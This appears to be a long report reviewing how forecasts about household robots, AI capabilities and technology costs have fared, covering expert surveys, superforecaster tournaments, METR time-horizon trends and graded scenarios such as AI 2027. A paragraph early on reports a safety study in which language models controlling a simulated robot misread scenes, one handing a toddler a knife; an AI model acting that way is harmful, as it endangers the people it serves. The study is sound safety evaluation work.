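An optimist can say that the forecasters of 1983 and 2007 were right that household robots mostly lacked software, and wrong only about when it would come. Language models can now do much of what was missing, such as recognizing the contents of an ordinary kitchen and planning what to do with them. This is supported by a simulated test called RoboColiseum, in which four leading language models beat specialized robot programs at following instructions and understanding space, according to 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. In one case a model recognized a pot but gripped it awkwardly, then lifted it properly with both hands once someone told it to use the handles. If a robot lacks only that kind of knowledge, more training could plausibly supply it.

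Sceptics can point to the same test, in which all four models did worse than a specialized program at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. They were also slow. In one set of trials the full system took 32.5 minutes on average, and nearly an hour when the researchers withheld feedback about errors in its movements. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra may have narrowed the skill gap, since it now leads Playground's ranking, but its results with dishes and laundry suggest hands remain a problem.

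Reliability matters more at home than these percentages suggest. A robot that succeeds 96 percent of the time and picks up 50 things a day will fail about twice a day. A failure with a bracket may waste a few seconds, but one with a glass or hot pan could hurt someone. Better planning would not remove this risk unless the robot could also notice an object slipping and correct its grip in time.

A robot can also be unsafe because it misunderstands its surroundings. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing. In control of the robot they often misread the scene, and the small model Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the rate can't be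 used to estimate how often this would happen in a real home. The results still weaken the argument from chatbots, because a model that answers questions about a kitchen sensibly may not act sensibly when it controls a robot there.

The optimists have better evidence than McComb or Gates had, because robots and models can now do measurable parts of the work that earlier machines could not. But nobody has yet combined the abilities these tests measured separately. Apollo 2 worked on one job in the real world, and GPT-6.2 Astra tried many jobs in a simulation. A household humanoid would have to do many jobs in a real home, among people, with no operator.

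Even a fully capable prototype would not put a robot in every home soon. Brooks warns that people often confuse the time research takes with the time deployment takes. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate about how soon machines could replace human workers, one participant expected 10 to 20 years to pass between a fully capable prototype and 100 million or more affordable robots. By that estimate, if a company finished the prototype in 2027, there would be 100 million robots between 2037 and 2047.

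## How expert panels and trained forecasters did

Most of the forecasters discussed so far gave only their own views, and many had something to sell. Surveys of specialists should avoid some of these problems, because the organizers ask everyone the same questions and keep the dull answers as well as the striking ones. Since the 2010s, researchers have also collected forecasts from people with unusually good records on earlier questions. Some forecasts from both groups can now be checked because the dates they covered have passed.

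### A finding that rested on the wrong column

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is a well-known attempt to compare experts with everyone else. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, had searched the literature back to the 1950s and collected 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

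Experts and non-experts made similar predictions about when human-level AI would arrive. Of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala counted as expert, 21 (34 percent) put it between 16 and 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts seemed to add nothing when predicting dates, and Armstrong and colleagues repeated the finding in 2014.

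The comparison turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that marked forecasts relying on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. An expert who gave reasons could therefore be counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who relied on experts could be counted as an expert. Five people, including Kurzweil and Brooks, appeared in both groups.

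Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation, and this time the groups differed, though the samples were small. Among researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead. The figure was 47 percent for futurists, 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were more than 75 years ahead.

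Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction but still thought that experts were bad at predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Their dates often differed by 50 years, and many had already passed. Psychologists have found that experts need prompt feedback to develop good judgment, and nobody gets prompt feedback on a forecast for 2040. These are good reasons for doubt, but even a correct version of the comparison could only have shown whether experts and other people gave similar answers, not whether experts were more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future.

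Grace's group later removed duplicates and other unsuitable entries, leaving 65 predictions. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* compares them with surveys and finds that people who answered a survey gave dates roughly a decade later than similar people who had volunteered a prediction in public. People who think AI is far off have less reason to say so publicly, which probably makes pundits as a group sound more optimistic than their fields.

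### What the early experts predicted

Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early predictions to their original sources to see whether AI had a history of hype. He concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, three decades after that deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to about 1994.

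Some of the most quoted predictions are less reliable as evidence. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald". Simon did predict in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within 20 years. But he also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work that needed "flexible manipulation" of rough surroundings, the kind of work household robots have struggled with.

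A 1972 survey gives a more balanced picture than the quotations. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent thought it would take longer. No such computer existed by 2022, so only the most cautious group was right.

Choosing experts by their standing would not have helped much at the time. Muehlhauser found that Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher whom AI researchers mostly ignored, was largely right in his 1965 criticisms of their methods. Armstrong and colleagues admit that, by any reasonable measure, the field's founders should have been more reliable than Dreyfus.

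Muehlhauser also warns against reading much into collections of old forecasts. About 70 percent of the forecasts in the cleaned dataset came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012.

### Two panels whose dates have come

In 2014, researchers from the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 1,896 experts whether AI and robots would have displaced more jobs than they created by 2025. Pew's *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs* (2014) reports that 48 percent said yes and 52 percent said no. The researchers invited people who were often quoted on technology or had made insightful predictions before, and warned that the sample did not represent any wider group. Only 19 percent of respondents described themselves as research scientists. The question began by stating that self-driving cars, digital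 agents and robots were "advancing rapidly", which encouraged respondents to extrapolate from those products.

American employers had almost 20 million more people on their payrolls at the end of 2025 than in 2014, and unemployment was lower. These figures don't show how many jobs AI created, because the population and the economy grew for other reasons. But the mass displacement that many in the 48 percent feared had not happened. The panel as a whole was hardly wrong, but it was split so evenly that its answer was nearly useless as a forecast.

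The written answers were more informative. Vint Cerf of Google, one of the designers of the internet, thought conversation with computers would become normal and Google search was "likely to become a dialog". By 2025 people could ask Google follow-up questions in a chat. His colleague Hal Varian expected people to interact with their devices day to day by voice, the same mistake Gartner made two years later. Michael Glassman of Ohio State University underestimated AI, predicting that people would be surprised by how limited it was.

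The World Economic Forum surveyed executives and experts from the technology industry in March 2015 and received 816 responses. Its report, *Deep Shift* (2015), lists 21 "tipping points", each with the average date respondents expected it and the share who expected it by 2025. The averages exclude everyone who answered "never", so they are earlier than the panel as a whole expected.

The table gives eight claims from the two surveys. The percentages are shares of respondents, not probabilities. A panel could agree unanimously that something was only slightly more likely than not.

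| Claim | Part | Deadline | Share expecting it by 2025 | Verdict | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: AI and robots will have displaced more jobs than they created | Adoption | End of 2025 | 48% | False | Too early |
| Pew (Cerf): search will become a dialogue | Product | End of 2025 | One respondent | True | None |
| Forum: 10% of reading glasses will connect to the internet | Adoption | End of 2023 | 86% | False | Too early |
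| Forum: 10% of cars on US roads will be driverless | Adoption | End of 2026 | 78% | False | Too early |
| Forum: AI will perform 30% of corporate audits | Adoption | End of 2025 | 75% | False | Too early |
| Forum: 90% of people will have regular internet access | Adoption | End of 2024 | 79% | False | Too early |
| Forum: the first robotic pharmacist in the US | Product | End of 2021 | 87% | Too vague to score | None recorded |
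| Forum: the first AI on a corporate board | Product | End of 2026 | 45% | Too vague to score | None recorded |

The forecast about cars was the furthest off. For it to be true, 29 million of the about 290 million vehicles on American roads would have to be driverless. Waymo's estimated fleet of 3,600 is about one eight-thousandth of that. Connected glasses sell in the millions each year, but billions of people wear glasses. The Forum described AI replacing functions that people performed, but people still run and sign audits. Auditors now use AI widely, so the audit forecast might be true if that counted as AI performing the audit.

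The panel's forecast for internet access was wrong too, even though the internet was already an established product with a long record of growth. The panel had expected nearly everyone to be online, but the share rose from 43 percent at the time of the survey to roughly three-quarters in 2025.

Two of the claims gave precise dates for vaguely defined events. A San Francisco hospital had used robots to pick and package medicines since 2011, so either a "robotic pharmacist" already existed or the term meant a machine that did much more. In 2014 a Hong Kong investment firm had announced that a program would vote on its investments, which could be seen as the appointment of the first AI director or as a publicity stunt.

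### The surveys of machine-learning researchers

AI Impacts has asked more careful questions of a better-defined group. In 2016 Katja Grace emailed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied. She asked when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Some respondents estimated the year by which AI would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of success, while others estimated the chance of success by a given year. She repeated the survey in 2022 and 2023.

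The wording of the question shifted the forecasts by decades. In 2016, when Grace asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, the median answer was 2061. When she asked about every occupation instead, it was 2138. The two dates should be close, because a job consists of tasks. The gap was still 69 years in 2023, when the answers were 2047 and 2116. The date for tasks moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

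GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the Americans it surveyed gave even odds of machines reaching that level by 2026, 35 years before the researchers' date of 2061. GovAI defined that level as machines being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than a typical person. Robots still struggle to load a dishwasher, so the public's date was too early, but it may yet prove closer than the researchers' date.

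Alexander graded the milestones in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023, and the 2016 panel looked remarkably good. Its median dates had been too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one error fell outside the range the researchers had given. The panel had put the high-school essay milestone in 2023, which Alexander judged exactly right. He was ready to give the panel great credit until he looked at the 2022 survey.

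AI had reached nine milestones by the time he wrote, and the 2022 panel had predicted all of them too late. For eight of them, the researchers had thought there was less than a 10 percent chance of success so soon. They also gave future dates for things that AI had already done. The program Pluribus had beaten leading poker players in 2019, but the panel expected this in 2027. ChatGPT, which came out three months after the survey, reached five more milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away. A confusing question wouldn't explain those five errors, though it might explain the earlier ones, since few people expect a survey to ask about something that has already happened.

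Alexander suspects that the researchers were mostly judging how hard each task sounded. They put easy-sounding tasks about three years away, medium ones five to ten years away and hard ones about 50. Someone who always answers "six years" will look brilliant if the event happens in six years and foolish if it happens in six months. Between 2016 and 2022, the typical milestone date moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to the same dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept predicting the same number of years ahead. The order in which the 2022 panel expected milestones to be reached also had almost no relation to the actual order, with a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2.

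More of the dates have now passed. The table uses Alexander's judgments up to 2023 and adds later results.

| Milestone | 2016 panel's date | 2022 panel's date | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Write simple sorting programs in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Give good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
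| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025 |
| Prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals | 2066 | 2037 | 2026 at the latest |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 | 2027 | Not yet |
| Beat the best players of the video game Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |

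In November 2025, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper. The best student had scored 90. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents took 88 hours to find a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions in mathematics, and the company published the solution in September 2026. The 2016 panel had expected AI to take 40 years to produce publishable theorems. Robots can fold laundry in demonstrations, but nobody seems to have shown one that does it as quickly and neatly as a skilled person.

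These results, which Alexander could not have known, further weaken the case for the 2016 panel. They also make the 2022 panel look somewhat better. Its two largest revisions correctly moved mathematics milestones earlier, by 24 and 29 years, and its forecast for the Putnam result was off by only two years.

In late 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers, and some still seemed unaware of what AI could do. CeSIA, a French center for AI safety, noted that they gave future dates for writing high-school essays and transcribing speech, which ChatGPT and Whisper arguably did already. Specialists in one part of machine learning may not follow the others closely, so even a large survey of researchers may include people who don't know what AI can already do at some tasks.

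### Forecasters with a track record

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, most of them about politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. The participants could discuss the questions and try to persuade each other. By 2025 the organizers knew the answers to 38 of the 172 questions, and they summarized the results in Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

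Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The percentages below are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

| AI result | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
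| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The same improvements in language models raised all of the scores, so it is fairer to treat the forecasts as one large mistake about the pace of progress than as four separate ones. If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the specialists' about 1 in 500. On average, specialists gave the results about two and a half times as much probability as superforecasters did, which suggests that knowing the field helped.

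Across all 38 questions in the tournament, however, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. Taking the median of many forecasts also improved accuracy considerably. But individual forecasters could not beat a rule that assumed no change, or one that extended the current trend. The organizers point out that such rules suited many of the questions, which concerned rare events that did not occur or quantities that changed slowly.

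Superforecasters and specialists were too optimistic about green technology. Specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists also expected machines to remove 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as was actually removed, and superforecasters expected 32 times as much. So neither group was so cautious that it underestimated every technology.

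Forecasters on Metaculus, a website that scores its users and gives more weight to those with good records, have had similar trouble with AI. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple statistical formula on both the AI questions and the rest, but by about 30 percent less on AI. The date it forecast for one version of general AI fell from 2055 to 2033 after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, rose again, and dropped sharply in April 2022, when Google published a paper on a larger language model. Some users defended the last change because the paper confirmed that bigger models kept improving, while others said forecasters should already have expected that.

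### The newer expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began regularly surveying a fixed group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Because the same people answer each time, the surveys can show who changes their mind and when. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts (including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and staff of policy institutes), 58 superforecasters and about 1,000 members of the public.

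The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The question had asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description at the end of 2030. The two measures differ because an expert who was certain that the share would be 23 percent would see no chance of a majority choosing "rapid". After readers pointed this out, the institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*.

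The panel's first forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. In April and May 2026, the organizers asked about time horizons, the length of software task an AI model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. They required success 80 percent of the time instead of the usual 50 percent. The best model at the time could complete tasks of 1.5 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts for the end of the year of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, the evaluator METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. That passed the public's forecast and came within 25 minutes of the other two, with more than seven months left in the year.

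Superforecasters are no longer more doubtful than the experts. They expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters' median date for it was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, though neither date can be scored yet. The institute defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

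### Too early on robots and cars, too late on language and mathematics

Specialists did no better than pundits at predicting driverless cars. Musk's forecast of a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020 was badly wrong, and the Forum's panel wrongly expected 29 million driverless cars by 2026. Brooks, working alone with a few rules of thumb, had a much better record on robots than either. On language and mathematics, both machine-learning researchers and superforecasters have underestimated progress since 2022, repeatedly giving dates that were too late or probabilities that were too low.

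Part of this contrast may come from the questions. The Forum asked how many people would use a product, while AI Impacts and the tournament mostly asked whether a machine could do a task. Adoption takes longer, so this difference would produce errors in the same direction even if the experts understood robots and language equally well. Laundry folding is a better comparison because it concerns only capability. The 2016 panel expected machines to fold laundry two years before they could write a high-school essay, and they have still not reached the laundry milestone.

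The pattern has exceptions. AI fell behind the forecasts for playing Angry Birds, even though the game is software. Simon's forecast for chess was 30 years too early, though chess is at least as abstract as the Putnam competition. The experts of the 1950s and 1960s were too early about almost everything, so forecasts about language and mathematics are not bound to be too late. The recent errors came when one method, training ever larger language models, improved many abilities at once, which few forecasters expected.

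The errors about hydrogen, carbon removal and internet access suggest that forecasters' trouble with physical technology extends beyond robots. All three required people to build, pay for and install equipment in large numbers, whereas an AI model can reach a new score on a mathematics test as soon as its developers finish training it.

Alexander warns against adjusting expert forecasts by assuming that experts always exaggerate or always lag behind. People tend to notice only the bias that supports the date they already prefer, and the experts may have already corrected for it. Results since then give some reason to adjust in different directions for different kinds of task, but they cover only a few dozen questions, many of which depended on the same burst of progress.

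## How forecasts from measured trends did

In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a rule that extended the current trend. Such a rule is also easier to test than a person's judgment, because it gives the same forecast whoever applies it. Researchers can run a hindcast, in which they apply the rule to the figures available by, say, 1980 and compare the forecasts with what happened next.

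### Prices as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, did this for the costs of 53 technologies. They started from a general form of Moore's law, in which a technology's cost falls by the same percentage every year. Real costs are less regular, so they treated the logarithm of the cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock. Taking logarithms turns equal percentage changes into equal steps. Shocks have lasting effects in this model, so after an unusually bad year the cost keeps falling from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

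To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last m years and added it τ times to the latest value. The expected squared error of this forecast grows in proportion to τ + τ²/m. The τ term comes from new shocks that accumulate over the forecast period. The τ²/m term comes from error in the estimate of the underlying yearly change, which is repeated in every year of the forecast.

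With m = 5, that expression equals 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead, 30 for ten years and 100 for twenty. The typical error is proportional to the square root of these values, so it is five times as large for a ten-year forecast as for a one-year forecast, and about nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013, after falling by about 10 percent a year (μ = −0.10), with yearly shocks of about 0.15. Ten more years at that rate would bring the price to 0.82 × e^(−1), or about 30 cents. For a forecast τ = 10 years ahead from m = 33 years of data, τ + τ²/m is about 13, so the typical error is 0.15 × √13, or 0.54 on the logarithmic scale. That gives roughly a two-in-three chance of a price between 18 and 52 cents, and about a one-in-six chance of a price under 18 cents. In late 2023 standard modules were selling for about 12 to 15 cents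 on the spot market, below the two-in-three range.

For the hindcast, Farmer and Lafond used only five yearly changes at a time, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tended to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond allowed for this, using the same setting for every technology, the predicted errors matched the real ones. (This correction widens the solar range to between 15 and 62 cents.) They found no significant bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead, but further out progress tended to be slightly slower than the trend.

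The method is fairly well calibrated, which nobody could establish for the pundits. But Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose full records showed no significant fall in cost, including crude oil, sugar and nuclear power. A forecaster in the past would not have had those records. Farmer and Lafond report that their basic results did not depend much on which data they included.

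Transistors became about 39 percent cheaper each year, black-and-white televisions 7 percent and electric cookers 2 percent. By comparing robots with watches and calculators, McComb applied the rate for chips to machines that also needed motors, gears and batteries.

Béla Nagy and colleagues compared several forecasting rules on nearly the same data in 2013. The two best were Moore's law, which ties cost to the passage of time, and Wright's law, which says that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law came first and Moore's "is not far behind". The two rules give the same forecast whenever production grows at a steady rate, and *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that they usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts.

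### Trend methods against expert judgment

Prices suit trend forecasting because somebody has usually recorded them. To study forecasts of events, researchers have to collect people's predictions and sort them by method. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) tested nine features of old forecasts. Only the method and how far ahead the forecaster was looking had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

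Experts nevertheless made the most forecasts of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods are best at predicting when. Under this report's scoring rule, more of the experts' misses would count as "late" and fewer as "false".

Carie Mullins, who worked on that study, had reached a similar result in a report for the US Defense Department in August 2012, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Since Mullins contributed to both, the two results are hardly independent evidence. The comparison may also make the quantitative methods look better than they are, because they only work where someone has already measured steady change, which may be easier to predict by any method.

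Two findings by Fye and colleagues fit poorly with the cases above. Forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, which the researchers could not explain. Forecasters were also as likely to be too late as too early, while most of the pundits were too early. However, the cases above over-represent memorable failures.

Experts' long-range forecasts can do badly even when the experts sound sure. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of these forecasts good and timely, though accuracy varied widely between fields.

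### From one hour to 27

For AI, the most closely watched series is METR's time horizon. METR pays experienced specialists to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The horizon is the task length at which the model's chance of success on that curve is 50 percent.

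METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several ways to misread a time horizon. The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it, and models usually finish several times faster than people. A model also doesn't succeed half the time at every task of that length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

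Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes. That horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster in 2024. A forecaster who rounded it up to an hour and extended the seven-month trend by 20 months, to November 2026, would have predicted 2^(20/7), or about seven hours. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours and a doubling time of about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

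The forecast was therefore too low by a factor of almost four. Forecasters who used only recent data would have done much better.

| Starting point | Doubling time | Period behind that rate | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 7 months | 2019 to early 2025 | 7 hours |
| 1 hour, March 2025 | 4 months | 2024 | 32 hours |
| 2.3 hours, August 2025 | 135 days | 2025 | 24 hours |

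METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives the four-month rate, and ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) gives the 135-day rate. A longer history gave better forecasts in Farmer and Lafond's price data, but a short one worked better for AI because the rate had changed. This was hard to know at the time. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for a horizon of eight hours by August 2025, but the best model's horizon was then a little over two hours.

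METR also revised its set of tasks in January 2026. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that joining the old estimates to the new ones left the long-run doubling time unchanged. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable on those tasks, and November's 27-hour figure comes from new, harder ones. The one-hour figure from 2025 and the 27-hour figure from 2026 are therefore not quite on the same scale.

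The seven-hour forecast was probably too low even allowing for errors in the human times. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the calculations to account for uncertainty in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, though a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. If the latest figure were 2.3 times too high, the corrected figure would still be about 12 hours.

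In January 2026, when the best model had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra published a forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because growth might have sped up. Then Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours in February, though the measurement was very noisy, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. On November's figures, the January forecast looks better than the revision. But the higher guess isn't clearly wrong, because Cotra had also doubted that METR could build tasks long enough to measure the true figure.

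### Scenarios that people have graded

Some forecasters combine several trends into a story about the future. The best-known such story is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes companies automating first coding and then AI research, and reaching superintelligence during 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared how fast each quantity had moved with its pace in the scenario, so a change that took 15 months instead of ten would score about 67 percent. Overall, progress had been about 65 percent as fast as predicted.

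| Forecast in *AI 2027* | Outcome | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Too early |
| Leading company worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI, by October 2025 | Too early |
| Leading company's annualized revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | OpenAI, about $20 billion | Slightly too late |

The summary figure depends on how the predictions are averaged and which forecast of time horizons is used. Seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, so Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category to keep these from dominating. Weighting all 15 equally gives 75 percent. The scenario's original graph of time horizons also contained an error. Progress was 66 percent as fast as on that graph, but 104 percent as fast as in a central run of the underlying model.

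Progress then sped up. By July 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 75 percent. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by as much as it did five months later in the scenario. They now expect AI to be able to replace the best human researchers in 2027. This relies on a rough estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In February they had calculated that if the slower pace continued, the final run-up to superintelligence would probably begin in 2028 or later, an extrapolation that lasted nine months.

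People who expected slower progress than the AI Futures Project's scenario have moved towards it. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had published later dates than the project, wrote a year afterwards that many of the specific predictions seemed "scarily close to our reality". Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that even his own "continuation of trend" figures for the end of 2026 had been too low. He judged that AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18.

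AI revenue has been less predictable. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, also extended trends in computing and algorithms. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* found that AI revenue was well below the roughly $100 billion a year the essay had sketched, since even the most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. The main claims of both works, about AI that matches or surpasses human researchers, are not yet due.

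### What a curve can't tell a forecaster

Even an accurate trend forecast covers only the quantity being measured. Kurzweil's curve for the price of computing could not show whether people would want displays in their glasses. METR's tasks are self-contained and mostly have answers that a program can check, whereas much real work requires knowledge of a particular project and its people. For its November update, METR also asked models to design new tests of AI. Its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

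OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how AI agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour tasks without help, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models. The 46 percent figure suggests a horizon of perhaps three hours in real research, about a ninth of METR's highest figure.

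Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap when the test is 80 percent success. Horizons extrapolated from METR's curve are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of this gap may be an artifact, and Naam discusses the objection that some real tasks are impossible. If nobody can do a quarter of tasks at every length, no model can reach 80 percent at any length. Even so, forecasting the benchmark is clearly different from forecasting office work.

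The forecaster also has to choose the series before knowing the outcome, because someone who chose afterwards could make the same forecast look good or bad. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's idea to a different set of machine-learning problems and found a doubling time of 4.8 months, not far from METR's. But it gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's estimate.

Equal steps on a graph are also not necessarily equal steps in ability, as *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues about AI measurements in general. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that, in METR's data, tasks that take people two minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from three minutes to half an hour was therefore much easier than going from half an hour to five hours. If so, some of the growth before 2025 required little improvement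 in ability, and the faster growth since then is more impressive.

Trends can also speed up or slow down. The iPod's storage stopped growing once customers had enough, and any trend in AI could flatten too. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its data because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential and gives little information about where the curve will level off. So far, growth in the time horizon has sped up. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, and forecast a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. By November the pace hadn't changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found similar accelerations mainly in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against answers a computer can check. Progress in other skills may not have sped up as much.

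### Erdil's case against extrapolating

Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made a more basic objection in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). He grants that trends are often the better guide to tasks that AI can already do at least passably. But he argues that most of AI's future value will come from tasks it can't yet do at all, and these have no trend to extend.

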